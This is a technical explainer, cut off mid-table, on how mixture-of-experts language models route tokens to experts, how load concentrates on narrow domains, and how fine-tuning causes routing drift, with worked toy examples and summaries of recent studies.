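# Routing drift and load imbalance when mixture-of-experts models are fine-tuned on narrow data

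## How a mixture-of-experts model sends tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model is a neural network that contains many parallel subnetworks, called experts, and runs only a few of them on each piece of input. *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1991 paper on adaptive mixtures of local experts. Many large language models with public weights now use this design, including recent ones from OpenAI, Alibaba's Qwen team and DeepSeek.

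A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes each token through a stack of Transformer blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through the whole feed-forward network, so adding parameters there increases the computation for every token. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces this network with a set of smaller ones, called experts, and a router, a small linear layer that scores the experts for each token. Each token goes through only some of the experts, so the model can have far more parameters than it uses per token. OLMoE, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, has 6.9 billion parameters and uses 1.3 billion of them per token. *OLMoE* (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues,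 2024) reports a controlled comparison in which a mixture-of-experts model needed about a third as many training tokens to match a dense model with the same number of active parameters. Training was only about twice as fast, because the larger model has more memory overhead.

Experts develop whatever roles they have during training, as *Mixture-of-Experts* (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026) stresses. The word "expert" can mislead, because nobody designs one for code and another for law. The model selects experts separately for every token at every layer, so two tokens in one sentence can take different paths, and so can the same word in different contexts.

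### One token through one layer

A token arrives at the layer as a hidden state h, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The list has 2,880 entries in OpenAI's gpt-oss models and 7,168 in DeepSeek-V3. The router multiplies h by a matrix W that has one row per expert:

z = Wh

The score zᵢ is the dot product of h with row i, so an expert scores high when h points in roughly the direction of its row. The layer then keeps the k experts with the highest scores and ignores the rest, which is top-k routing. Each selected expert processes h and returns a vector of the same length. Finally the layer multiplies each of these vectors by a gate weight gᵢ, adds them up, and adds the original h:

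y = h + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h), with the sum running over the k selected experts

Here Eᵢ(h) is the output of expert i, and y is what the next block receives. (Real models also normalise h before the router and experts see it, a step the equation leaves out.)

Suppose a toy layer has four experts and k = 2. The hidden state is h = (1, 2), and the router's rows are (0.5, 0.75) for expert 1, (1, 0) for expert 2, (−0.4, 0.6) for expert 3 and (1, −1) for expert 4. The scores are then 2.0, 1.0, 0.8 and −1.0, so experts 1 and 2 process the token. Expert 3's score is only 0.2 below expert 2's. Suppose also that the gate weights are 0.73 and 0.27, and that expert 1 returns (2, 1) and expert 2 returns (−1, 3). The weighted sum is (1.19, 1.54), and adding h gives y = (2.19, 3.54).

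Experts 3 and 4 contributed nothing to y, so training on this token does not update them. Back-propagation calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. For this token, a change inside either expert would not alter the loss. *OpenMoE* (2024) states the general rule that back-propagation updates only the experts that a token activates.

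The router has far fewer parameters than the experts it chooses between. DeepSeek-V3 has 256 routed experts in each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers (DeepSeek, 2024), so W has about 1.8 million parameters per layer and 106 million in all, under 0.02% of the model's 671 billion. In gpt-oss-120b, the feed-forward part, which consists almost entirely of experts, holds 114.7 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

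### From scores to gate weights

Router scores can be any number, positive or negative, and a gate weight should be a positive fraction. Two functions do most of this conversion in current models. The softmax makes the experts compete for a fixed total of one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The sigmoid, 1 / (1 + exp(−zᵢ)), squeezes each score into the range from 0 to 1 without reference to the other experts.

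Models also differ in what they do after that. OLMoE takes the softmax over all experts and uses the selected experts' values as they stand, so the gate weights add up to less than one. gpt-oss takes the softmax over the selected experts only. DeepSeek-V3 applies the sigmoid and then divides each selected expert's value by the sum over the selected ones. The toy scores give these gate weights:

| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 |
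|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router score | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −1.0 |
| Softmax over all experts (OLMoE) | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax over the selected experts (gpt-oss) | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid, divided by the selected sum (DeepSeek-V3) | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

All of these functions rise with the score, so by themselves they pick the same two experts, but they weight them differently. Expert 2 supplies barely a quarter of the total in one row and nearly half in another. For DeepSeek-V4, its newest model, DeepSeek (2026) replaced the sigmoid with the square root of the softplus, ln(1 + exp(zᵢ)), which would give weights of 0.56 and 0.44 on the toy scores.

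ElKady and colleagues explain why many developers rescale the weights to add up to one. When the router's scores are nearly equal, a softmax over all experts gives most of the probability to experts that do not run, and this alone shrinks the layer's output. In OLMoE, the scores of experts that do not run also affect the gate weights of those that do, because the softmax denominator includes every score. If expert 3's score rose from 0.8 to 0.95, it would still not run, but expert 1's gate weight would fall from 0.58 to 0.57. Training on this token can therefore adjust the router rows of experts 3 and 4 in OLMoE, even though it cannot change the experts themselves. In gpt-oss and DeepSeek-V3, the prediction error on this token gives those two rows no gradient.

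### Shared experts and the models in use

Some models add one or more shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores. The layer equation gains a term:

y = h + Σ Eₛ(h) + Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(h)

The first sum runs over the shared experts, which have no gate weight in DeepSeek's design, and the second runs over the selected routed experts. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *DeepSeekMoE*, proposed this arrangement to avoid duplication. Tokens sent to different experts often require the same common knowledge, and without a shared expert, several routed experts may each store a copy of it. They also argued for many small experts over a few large ones. Choosing 2 experts from 16 allows 120 combinations. Splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 from the resulting 64 raises that to about 4.4 billion, for the same amount of computation.

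Researchers disagree about whether shared experts help. Muennighoff and colleagues compared a layer that selects 4 of 32 experts with one that selects 3 of 31 and always runs a shared one. The version with the shared expert did slightly worse. They note that it allows only 4,495 combinations of experts, compared with 35,960 for the other, and they left shared experts out of OLMoE. Qwen (2025) also dropped them from Qwen3 after using them in the previous generation, while DeepSeek has kept one per layer. The choice matters for fine-tuning because a shared expert processes every training token, however narrow the data, and so can learn new behaviour whichever other experts the router selects.

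The models that appear most often in research on routing vary widely in how thinly they spread their tokens:

| Model | Routed experts per layer | Selected per token | Shared experts | Parameters: total / active | Tokens per routed expert at equal load |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 64 | 8 | 0 | 6.9B / 1.3B | 12.5% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32 | 4 | 0 | 20.9B / 3.6B | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 128 | 8 | 0 | 30.5B / 3.3B | 6.3% |
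| gpt-oss-120b | 128 | 4 | 0 | 116.8B / 5.1B | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 256 | 8 | 1 | 671B / 37B | 3.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 384 | 6 | 1 | 1.6T / 49B | 1.6% |

The last column is the number of experts selected divided by the number available. This fraction matters because fine-tuning sets are small. If a million training tokens were spread perfectly evenly, each OLMoE expert would process 125,000 of them and each routed expert in DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 15,600, but real data never spreads that evenly. The selections also add up across layers. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* (2026) reports that Qwen3-30B-A3B has 48 layers, so a single token passes through 384 expert selections.

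The first three mixture-of-experts layers of DeepSeek-V4 are an exception to the routing described above. In these layers, a fixed hash function picks the experts from the token's ID, regardless of context, so fine-tuning cannot change which experts a token reaches there.

### Why pretraining needs pressure towards even load

An expert's load is the share of a layer's token assignments that it receives. Nothing in the layer equation keeps loads even, and without balancing they become very uneven. If one expert produces slightly more useful outputs than the others early in pretraining, training raises its router scores. It then receives more tokens and therefore more updates, which improve it further. Pan and colleagues describe this loop as self-reinforcing, and Muennighoff and colleagues observed it in a model they trained without any balancing pressure. In the first layer, every token initially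 went to the same expert, and a second expert later received some of them. The other experts took up memory but stayed almost unused, and the paper calls them "dead weights". The model's loss was also worse than that of an otherwise identical model trained with balancing.

Balanced loads also matter for speed, because developers usually place experts on different processors, and one overloaded expert can hold up the whole layer while the other processors wait. So pretraining almost always includes some correction, either a load-balancing loss (an extra training loss that is lowest when loads are equal) or, in DeepSeek's recent models, mainly a selection bias, which is a number that the layer adds to an expert's score when picking the top k experts but not when computing the gate weight. The correction sends some tokens to experts that are not their best match, and DeepSeek warns that too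 strong a balancing loss harms the model. A pretrained router therefore reflects a compromise between accuracy and even loads, learned from a very broad mixture of text.

### Which parameters fine-tuning may change

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a much smaller and more selective dataset. For DeepSeek-V3, all training after pretraining and context extension, including fine-tuning, took about 5,000 of the total 2.79 million processor-hours.

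Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict example answers to prompts, token by token. Full fine-tuning can change the router, the attention parameters, and every expert that receives a training token. Training can therefore fit the same data either by changing what the experts compute or by leaving them largely unchanged and sending tokens to different experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) treats the second as a hazard, because routing changes alone can reduce the loss while the experts that needed correcting stay uncorrected.

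Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is an alternative to full fine-tuning that trains far fewer parameters. It freezes the original weight matrices, adds the product of two thin matrices to some of them, and trains only the thin matrices. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 entries, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. These corrections, called adapters, may be placed on the attention parts, the experts, the router or any combination of them, and their placement determines what training can change. ElKady and colleagues put them only on the attention projections when they fine-tuned Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B, a model that handles audio and video as well as text. They froze the router because their audit had found the pretrained routing well organised, with every expert in use, and they thought they had more to lose than to gain by training it. Even with the router's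 weights W frozen, the same input may reach different experts, which is called routing drift, because the router's scores are Wh and its input h depends on the attention parts that did change.

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers instead of learning from examples. A checker or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Like supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning can change any parameter the engineer has not frozen. Preference tuning, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers and was the last step in training OLMoE, can too. Most developers use several of these methods in sequence. For DeepSeek-V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics or coding, by supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to imitate the specialists.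 Each specialist is a narrow fine-tune of a mixture-of-experts model, so narrow fine-tuning is well established at the largest scale.

Fine-tuning such a model on one kind of text, such as contracts, program code or refusals of dangerous requests, raises three questions. The first is which experts process most of the tokens when all the input comes from a single domain. The second is whether training changes the experts' parameters, the router's parameters or the hidden states that the router scores. The third is what stays the same, since an expert that received few training tokens may still compute what it did before when the router sends it later input.

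## Why text from one domain gathers on a few experts

Load is uneven before fine-tuning starts. When a pretrained mixture-of-experts model processes a body of program code, a minority of the experts in many layers handle most of the tokens. Routing concentration is this uneven load within one layer on one dataset. Developers add a correction during pretraining to keep loads even, but it works on a mixture of many domains, so the total load can be even while the load from individual domains is uneven.

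### Even in total, uneven in each domain

Suppose a layer has 8 experts and the pretraining text consists of four domains of equal size. Each domain sends 40% of its load to each of its own two experts and splits the remaining 20% evenly among the other six, about 3.3% each.

| Load per expert | Experts 1–2 | Experts 3–4 | Experts 5–6 | Experts 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 40% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
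| Code | 3.3% | 40% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Mathematics | 3.3% | 3.3% | 40% | 3.3% |
| Law | 3.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% | 40% |
| All four together | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Expert 3 receives 40% of the code tokens and 3.3% of the tokens from each of the other three domains. Each domain is a quarter of the mixture, so expert 3 receives 10% + 2.5% = 12.5% of all tokens, or one eighth. Every other expert receives the same share, so a load-balancing loss computed over the whole mixture has no imbalance to correct.

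When an engineer fine-tunes this model on code alone, only the second row applies. Two of the eight experts carry 40% of the load each, or 80% together, and the other six carry 3.3% each. The coefficient of variation, a common measure of such unevenness, is the standard deviation of the loads divided by their mean. For the same model, it is 0 on the mixture and 15.9 / 12.5, or about 1.27, on code.

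There is a limit to how uneven one domain can be. If a domain makes up a share s of the mixture, and the mixture loads all E experts equally, then the domain cannot bring any expert more than that expert's whole load of 1/E. An expert's load f within the domain therefore satisfies

s × f ≤ 1/E, or f ≤ 1/(sE)

In the example, the limit is 50%. For a domain that makes up 1% of the text, the limit is 100 times the equal share, so it hardly constrains routing. A token's k experts are all different, so no expert can exceed 1/k of a layer's assignments anyway. Balancing therefore constrains rare kinds of text least, and fine-tuning data is often one of these kinds. Hebrew fits this pattern. *Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs* reports that the final layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B and Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano send Hebrew to a narrow subset of experts but spread English more evenly.

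The load can be even across the whole mixture whether each domain uses a few experts or spreads over all of them. Training tends towards specialisation because specialisation lowers the prediction error. In *MoE Routing Testbed*, Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026) trained small models in a setup similar to the 8-expert example. They used equal shares of Wikipedia text in eight languages, mostly with different scripts. The models selected 4 of 32 experts for each token, so each language could have four experts to itself. For comparison, they also trained models in which tokens typical of a language could reach only that language's four experts. This hand-designed routing beat every learned router they tried when it covered only about half the tokens, but it did worst when it covered all of them, because digits, punctuation and names occur in every language.

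The same experiments show that the effect of balancing depends on how much text it covers. Falke and colleagues balanced the load over 1, 2, 8, 16 or 64 sequences at a time. With one sequence, the load became more even only as the experts became less specialised. With more sequences, the load could be much more even and the experts much more specialised, and the pattern held in a model 35 times larger. A single sequence usually comes from one domain, so balancing within it works against the arrangement in the table. How strongly a finished model concentrates narrow text on a few experts may therefore depend partly on how many sequences its training code balanced together.

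### Load in models that nobody has fine-tuned

*MoE-Sieve* (Manzoni, 2026) measured expert load in three pretrained models on ten datasets, ranging from school mathematics and Python exercises to general-knowledge questions and Wikipedia text. For each model and dataset, Manzoni ran the data through the model once, without computing gradients, and counted how often each layer selected each expert. The table gives averages over the ten datasets.

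| | OLMoE-1B-7B | Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | DeepSeek-MoE-16B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected / routed experts per layer | 8 / 64 | 4 / 60 | 6 / 64 |
| Shared experts | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Coefficient of variation within layers | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Coefficient of variation of totals over all layers | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Load on the busiest quarter of experts | 53.0% | 37.4% | 42.6% |
| Experts with less than half an equal share | 28.5% | 5.2% | 11.0% |

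Equal load would put 25% on the busiest quarter, so all three models concentrate, OLMoE much more than Qwen1.5-MoE.

Manzoni stresses that the coefficient of variation of expert load is 4.0 to 4.9 times as large within layers as it is for each expert's total over the whole model, and takes this as a sign that the balancing loss evens out the totals but leaves single layers uneven. The ratio is weaker evidence than it looks, because experts with the same number in different layers are separate networks. Adding up unrelated loads over L layers shrinks the coefficient of variation by a factor of about √L, whatever the balancing loss does. For models with 16, 24 and 27 mixture-of-experts layers, that factor is 4.0, 4.9 and 5.2, close to the ratios of 4.0, 4.9 and 4.9 that Manzoni measured. The figures within layers do not have this problem, and they are the ones that matter for fine-tuning.

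Averaging over ten datasets also hides how uneven the load is on the narrow ones. On Spider, a set of questions to be translated into database queries, 12 of OLMoE's 16 layers have a coefficient of variation above 1.27, the value in the 8-expert example. In the most uneven layer, the busiest 16 experts take 75% of the load. Out of a million such tokens, each of those 16 would process about 375,000 on average, and each of the other 48 about 42,000. At equal load, each expert would process 125,000.

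Newer models with many more experts also distribute text unevenly. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models*, ran 500,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and 500,000 of code through Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which selects 8 of 256 experts in each of its 40 layers. Most layers used every expert at least once, and no layer left more than one idle. The loads were still far from equal, although Chen and Yao call the routing well balanced, which it is compared with a collapsed router. The Gini coefficient of the loads, which is 0 when they are equal and close to 1 when one expert gets everything, was 0.58 on Wikipedia and 0.49 on code. The code row of the 8-expert example has a coefficient of 0.55, and Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, with 512 experts per layer, had one of 0.53.

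Wikipedia text is the more concentrated of the two in Qwen3.6, but in OLMoE the programming datasets are the most concentrated and Wikipedia is among the least, so a narrow subject evidently does not fully explain the concentration. The mix of pretraining text may also contribute, since a domain that makes up a large share of it has less room to be routed unevenly, but neither study tests this.

### Which experts are busy, and in which layers

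The busiest experts differ between domains. Manzoni compared the 16 busiest OLMoE experts on pairs of datasets using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. Two programming datasets, MBPP and CodeAlpaca, scored 0.83, so they share 14 or 15 of the 16. MBPP and Wikipedia text scored 0.13, so they share fewer than 4. Two random lists would share 4 on average, so knowing the busiest experts for code doesn't help predict the busiest experts for Wikipedia.

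Chen and Yao found that in Qwen3.6, code and Wikipedia share 16% of their 64 busiest experts, less than the 25% expected by chance. The half of the experts used most on code account for 81% of the routing on code, while the half used most on Wikipedia account for only 38% of it. The mixture argument predicts this kind of result, because when total load is even across experts, an expert that is very busy in one large domain has to be less busy in the others.

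Wang, Chen and colleagues at DeepSeek reported the pattern early on in *Let the Expert Stick to His Last* (2024). They studied DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects 6 of 64 routed experts, on mathematics, code and four specialised tasks, including legal judgments and translation from Cherokee. They drew two samples from each task and compared the six most used experts in each layer. Samples from the same task shared nearly all six, while samples from different tasks shared almost none. On any one task, a small number of experts received most of the gate weight.

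From this they developed expert-specialised fine-tuning (ESFT), which trains only the experts that are busiest on the task's data and freezes everything else. One version selects experts, starting with the busiest, until they cover 20% of the layer's assignments. Across tasks, ESFT trained between 2 and 15 experts per layer on average. The low threshold explains part of this concentration, because 13 of 64 experts would reach 20% even at equal load. The task scores are more informative than these counts. The better version of ESFT raised the average score from 33.6 to 50.2, and full fine-tuning reached 51.0. Training random experts instead lowered the score by 2.8 points in one version and 4.4 in the other.

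Manzoni later found much the same with LoRA on OLMoE and Qwen1.5-MoE. Putting adapters on only the busiest quarter of the routed experts scored within one percentage point of putting them on all the routed experts, in every combination of model and task. On school mathematics with OLMoE, a random quarter did 2.5 points worse. Training the busy experts can evidently provide most of the benefit of fine-tuning on a narrow dataset, but the lightly loaded experts may still matter for other things.

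Concentration also changes with depth. In all three of Manzoni's models, it is lowest in or near the first layer and at least doubles deeper in the network. In DeepSeek-MoE on Spider, for example, the coefficient of variation rises from 0.53 in the first mixture-of-experts layer to 1.19 at its peak. Manzoni interprets this to mean that early layers do work that every text needs, while later ones specialise. Chen and Yao measured how much the expert loads for code and Wikipedia differ, on a scale with a maximum of 0.69. In Qwen3.6, the difference rose from 0.14 in the first layer to 0.34 in the last. The location of the peak differs between studies. For Hebrew it is in the last layers, while ESFT needed the fewest experts in the middle layers.

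Manzoni attributes the differences between the three models to shared experts, which would take over much of the general work and leave less variation among the routed experts. Qwen1.5-MoE has four shared experts and the most even load, while OLMoE has none and the least even load. The explanation is plausible, but shared experts could also have the opposite effect. Dai and colleagues introduced them to free the routed experts for specialised work, which should concentrate each domain's text on fewer routed experts. A comparison of three models that also differ in expert size and training data cannot settle which explanation is right. Qwen3.6 has a shared expert in every layer, and its Gini coefficients are still around a half.

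### Results that point the other way

*Router Prior Bias* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes routing in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the model behind ESFT, as nearly uniform and varying little by domain. The researchers added up the absolute differences between each expert's average load and an equal load, a sum that can range from 0 to almost 2. On mathematics, it was 0.14 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.54 for Moonshot AI's Moonlight-16B-A3B, which has the same number and size of experts. The difference between the loads on mathematics and on code was 0.07 in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 0.37 in Moonlight.

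The conflict with the ESFT study probably arises partly because Lee and colleagues averaged the load over all layers first, which flattens it for the same reason that Manzoni's totals look flat. OLMoE would also seem fairly even on this measure. In addition, the six busiest experts can change completely from task to task even when all the loads are close together. Averaging does not explain why DeepSeek-V2-Lite seems more even than Moonlight, since Lee and colleagues measured both in the same way. They suggest that the scoring rule could be responsible, because DeepSeek-V2-Lite uses a softmax and Moonlight uses a sigmoid with a selection bias, but they did not test this.

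So the amount of concentration depends on the model, and it is better to measure it than to assume it. Measuring it takes little data: Manzoni found almost the same busiest experts using a random tenth of a dataset as using the whole.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that load concentrates on largely the same few experts whatever the domain. They tested OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. The most heavily used experts were nearly the same in every domain, with an average Jaccard index of about 0.87. In the layers they present in detail, a "standing committee" of two to five experts took between 30% and 70% of the routing weight. If this overlap held for text in general, fine-tuning on law and fine-tuning on biology would mostly train the same experts.

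The method makes this hard to generalise. Unless they state otherwise, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each question, and multiple-choice questions in one format tend to end alike. Their Gini coefficients also suggest this, since each is only slightly higher than one token repeated over and over would give. For OLMoE, a single token sent to 8 of 64 experts with equal weights gives 1 − 8/64 = 0.875, and the reported value is 0.896. The single-token and reported values are 0.906 and 0.921 for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, and 0.938 and 0.947 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. A more general difficulty is that an expert that is very busy in every domain is also very busy on the mixture, which is the imbalance that pretraining corrects.

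They observed that words such as "the", "in" and "which" went to the same experts whatever the subject, while technical terms scattered over many experts. This pattern seems likely to hold more widely. It agrees with Falke and colleagues' finding that only about half the tokens benefit from routing by domain. Contracts and program code both contain plenty of ordinary words and punctuation, so some experts will receive many tokens from almost any dataset.

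### Does training make the concentration worse?

Fine-tuning on one domain could restart the feedback loop that pretraining sets off when nothing balances the load. The loop runs through the gradient of the router scores. In a model that takes the softmax over the selected experts only, the gradient for a selected expert i is

∂L/∂zᵢ = gᵢ (aᵢ − ā), where aᵢ = (∂L/∂y) · Eᵢ(h) and ā = Σ gⱼ aⱼ

Here L is the loss, and aᵢ is the rate at which the loss would change if the layer added more of expert i's output. A negative aᵢ means the expert helps. Training moves each score against its gradient, so it raises the score of any selected expert that helps more than the weighted average. It does this by moving the expert's row in the router towards h, which also raises the expert's score for every token with a similar hidden state. The expert also trains on these tokens and gets better at them, so aᵢ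 becomes more negative and the next update raises the score again.

The four-expert layer worked through earlier shows why this need not end in collapse. Experts 1 and 2 ran, with gate weights of 0.73 and 0.27 and outputs of (2, 1) and (−1, 3). Suppose the loss falls by one unit for every unit added to the first entry of y. Then a₁ = −2, a₂ = 1 and ā = −1.19, and the gradients are −0.59 for expert 1 and +0.59 for expert 2. Expert 1's score rises and expert 2's falls by the same amount. Expert 1 now has a larger gate weight, but its load has not changed, because the router had already selected it for this token. If expert 2's score keeps falling, it will drop below expert 3's, which was only 0.2 lower, and the router will send the token to expert 3 instead. Load becomes more concentrated only if the router also sends the favoured experts tokens that used to go elsewhere.

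OLMoE's version of the softmax strengthens the loop somewhat, because when the selected experts together reduce the loss, training also lowers the score of every expert that did not run.

The experts also differ a great deal by the time fine-tuning starts, though they are almost interchangeable early in pretraining. A fine-tuning run is short and usually makes small updates.

Several studies have tracked load during training, but in experts newly added to an existing model. *LiME* (2026) trained sets of four added experts to classify film reviews as positive or negative. Without balancing, the entropy of their load was 1.127, compared with 1.386 for perfectly equal use. The paper describes this as severe imbalance, but it is equivalent to about three of the four experts in equal use, which is uneven and still far from collapse. In *LD-MoLE* (2025), which adds LoRA adapters as experts, the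 pattern of activation was much the same after ten passes through the data as after one. That does not look like a feedback loop that continues throughout training, though the comparison mainly concerns how many experts each layer activates.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, found a shift towards concentration when they trained a model that handles images and text on eight tasks in turn, again with LoRA adapters as experts. After each stage, they froze the experts and retrained the router on the first task. The more tasks the experts had been trained on, the lower the entropy of the retrained router's output. Lower entropy means that the router prefers some experts more sharply, but it doesn't measure how many tokens they receive. In all three studies, the routers also started without pretrained routing, so they resemble early pretraining more than the fine-tuning of a finished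 mixture-of-experts model.

Evidence from finished models is limited. *ProbMoE* (2026) shows that its own routing method produces a broader load after fine-tuning than the method it replaces, but that comparison does not show whether ordinary fine-tuning had narrowed the load. Lee and colleagues compared the load before and after fine-tuning Moonlight on 20,000 mathematics examples without any balancing. The load on held-out mathematics shifted by a total variation distance of 0.32, which on the usual definition means that nearly a third of it went to different experts. This distance does not show whether the load became more concentrated or more even, and it was almost the same, at 0.31, when they added a load-balancing loss, which pushes towards equal load.

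*Mixture of Experts for Low-Resource LLMs*, the only study here that tracked how evenly text was spread across experts, found that further pretraining spread Hebrew over more experts and removed much of the crowding in the last layers. But 40% of the training text was English and the training used a small load-balancing loss, both of which work against the loop. Without that loss, the routing stayed closer to its pretrained state and did not collapse. In a comparison on Japanese, supervised fine-tuning alone left most of the deepest layers' crowding in place.

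None of these studies compares a pretrained model's expert load on a narrow dataset before and after fine-tuning on that dataset alone, without balancing. This is the simplest comparison, and it would take one extra pass through the data before training and one after. There is good evidence that load is usually already concentrated when narrow fine-tuning begins, but very little evidence on whether fine-tuning concentrates it further.

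## How fine-tuning changes which experts a token reaches

An expert's load is the number of tokens routed to it, so it can stay the same even when different tokens reach the expert. This routing drift can change an input's gate weights as well as the experts it reaches. When Lee and colleagues fine-tuned Moonlight-16B-A3B on mathematics, nearly a third of the load moved to different experts, but more than half of the individual expert selections changed.

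### Two sources of drift

A router computes its scores as z = Wh, so they can change because the router's weights W change or because the hidden state h does. Let ΔW and Δh be the changes that fine-tuning makes to each. The new scores are (W + ΔW)(h + Δh), and subtracting the old ones leaves

Δz = ΔW h + W Δh + ΔW Δh

The first term is the change in the router's weights multiplied by the old hidden state, and the second is the change in the hidden state multiplied by the old weights. The second term appears whenever training has changed something the token passes through before reaching this router, such as attention parameters or the experts of earlier layers. The last is a cross term, the product of two small changes, so it is usually much smaller than the others.

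The four-expert layer used earlier had h = (1, 2) and selected experts 1 and 2, with expert 3 only 0.2 behind expert 2. Suppose fine-tuning adds (0.04, 0.05) to expert 3's row of the router and (−0.05, 0.05) to the hidden state:

| | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score before fine-tuning | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| ΔW h (router weights) | 0 | +0.14 |
| W Δh (hidden state) | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| ΔW Δh (cross term) | 0 | +0.0005 |
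| Score after fine-tuning | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Expert 3 was originally 0.20 behind expert 2. The new router weights raise it relative to expert 2 by 0.14 and the new hidden state by another 0.10, so both changes are needed for expert 3 to move ahead and replace expert 2.

### Why a small change can swap experts

The selection margin is the gap between the score of the last expert selected and that of the first one left out. If those scores are 1.30 and 1.25, the margin is 0.05. If the first fell to 1.27 and the second rose to 1.28, their difference would change by 0.06 and the experts would swap. Adding 0.5 to both would not change the selection, because only relative shifts matter. Sakthivel, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Launch-Bound and Substitutable*, point out that a disturbance smaller than the margin does not change the selection. More precisely, no swap can happen if every score moves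 by less than half the margin.

Margins differ from token to token, so the same fine-tune can leave one token's experts unchanged and replace most of another's. Each unselected expert also has its own margin, which *GRIP* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) defines as how far its score can rise before it displaces a selected expert. In models with a selection bias, the margin includes the bias, so adjusting the bias can swap experts even when W and h stay the same.

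Gate weights change smoothly with the scores, but the set of selected experts changes abruptly. With a softmax over the selected experts, as in gpt-oss, the toy layer gives experts 1 and 2 weights of 0.73 and 0.27 before the swap, and experts 1 and 3 weights of 0.74 and 0.26 after it. The weights are almost the same, but a different expert now supplies about a quarter of the mixture.

### How the training signal reaches the router

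The choice of the top k experts stays constant until an unselected expert outscores a selected one, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. The prediction error reaches the router only through the gate weights of the experts that ran. Training therefore does not compare an expert that runs with the one that would replace it.

In the toy layer's gradient example, expert 2 was making the prediction worse, and its score had a gradient of 0.59, so the gradient of its router row is 0.59 times h. With plain gradient descent and a step size of 0.01, one update subtracts 0.0059 × (1, 2) from the row, which lowers the score by about 0.03. If the gradient stayed at 0.59, the seventh update would push expert 2 below expert 3, and expert 3 would take over the token even though training had never tested its output on that token. Expert 3 might be better or worse than expert 2, but the gradient reflects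 that only once expert 3 runs. In OLMoE, the rows of unselected experts do receive a gradient, but it too depends only on how useful the selected experts were.

For another token with hidden state h′, the same update lowers expert 2's score by 0.0059 × (h · h′). Fine-tuning on narrow data can therefore reroute tokens in quite different text if their hidden states resemble those of the training tokens.

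Fine-tuning updates attention parameters and experts in earlier layers to reduce the prediction error. As a by-product, this changes the hidden states and shifts the scores of every later router. Training can also change those scores in a directed way, because the gradient passes back through the router's weights W to the hidden state h, even when W is frozen. Freezing W removes ΔW h and the cross term ΔW Δh, but training can still alter the gate weights through W Δh.

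### How one swap leads to others

A swap changes the layer's output, which is the starting point for the next layer's hidden state. In the toy layer, the output was originally (2.19, 3.54). Suppose expert 3 returns (1, −1) for this token, and expert 1 still returns (2, 1). After the swap, the output is about (2.7, 2.5), a distance of about 1.1 from the original. The change in the hidden state that helped cause the swap had a length of only 0.07. If expert 2 had kept its place, the output would have moved by about 0.03.

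The next router therefore receives a much larger Δh than this one did, and is more likely to swap experts too. Attention then carries the change to later tokens. Real swaps are usually milder than this one, because the expert at the selection boundary tends to have the smallest gate weight and, in many models, is one of eight selected experts. The effects still add up over dozens of layers, and Zhu and colleagues observe that drift in hidden states accumulates with depth.

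Compression also causes routing drift, without any training. Sakthivel and colleagues rounded the weights of OLMoE to 4 bits, which replaced an average of 0.53 of the eight experts selected for a token in each layer. When they left the routers at full precision and rounded the rest, drift fell by only 20%, so most of it came from changes in the hidden states that the routers receive. Fine-tuning also causes drift by changing the hidden states, but the proportion may differ because rounding errors are closer to random noise than fine-tuning updates are.

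### What each measure of drift misses

Researchers measure drift by running the same text through the model before and after fine-tuning and comparing the routing. They can compare it at one of several levels, and the results can differ greatly depending on the level.

The coarsest method compares the experts' loads. Its usual summary is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in load share and runs from 0 to 1. It does not match tokens with themselves, so it can miss drift completely. Suppose a layer selects two of four experts, and half the tokens are of type A and half of type B. Fine-tuning could exchange the two types' experts or reshuffle the pairs:

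| | Experts for A | Experts for B | Load of each expert | Top-k overlap | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 25% | – | – |
| After an exchange | 3 and 4 | 1 and 2 | 25% | 0 | 0 |
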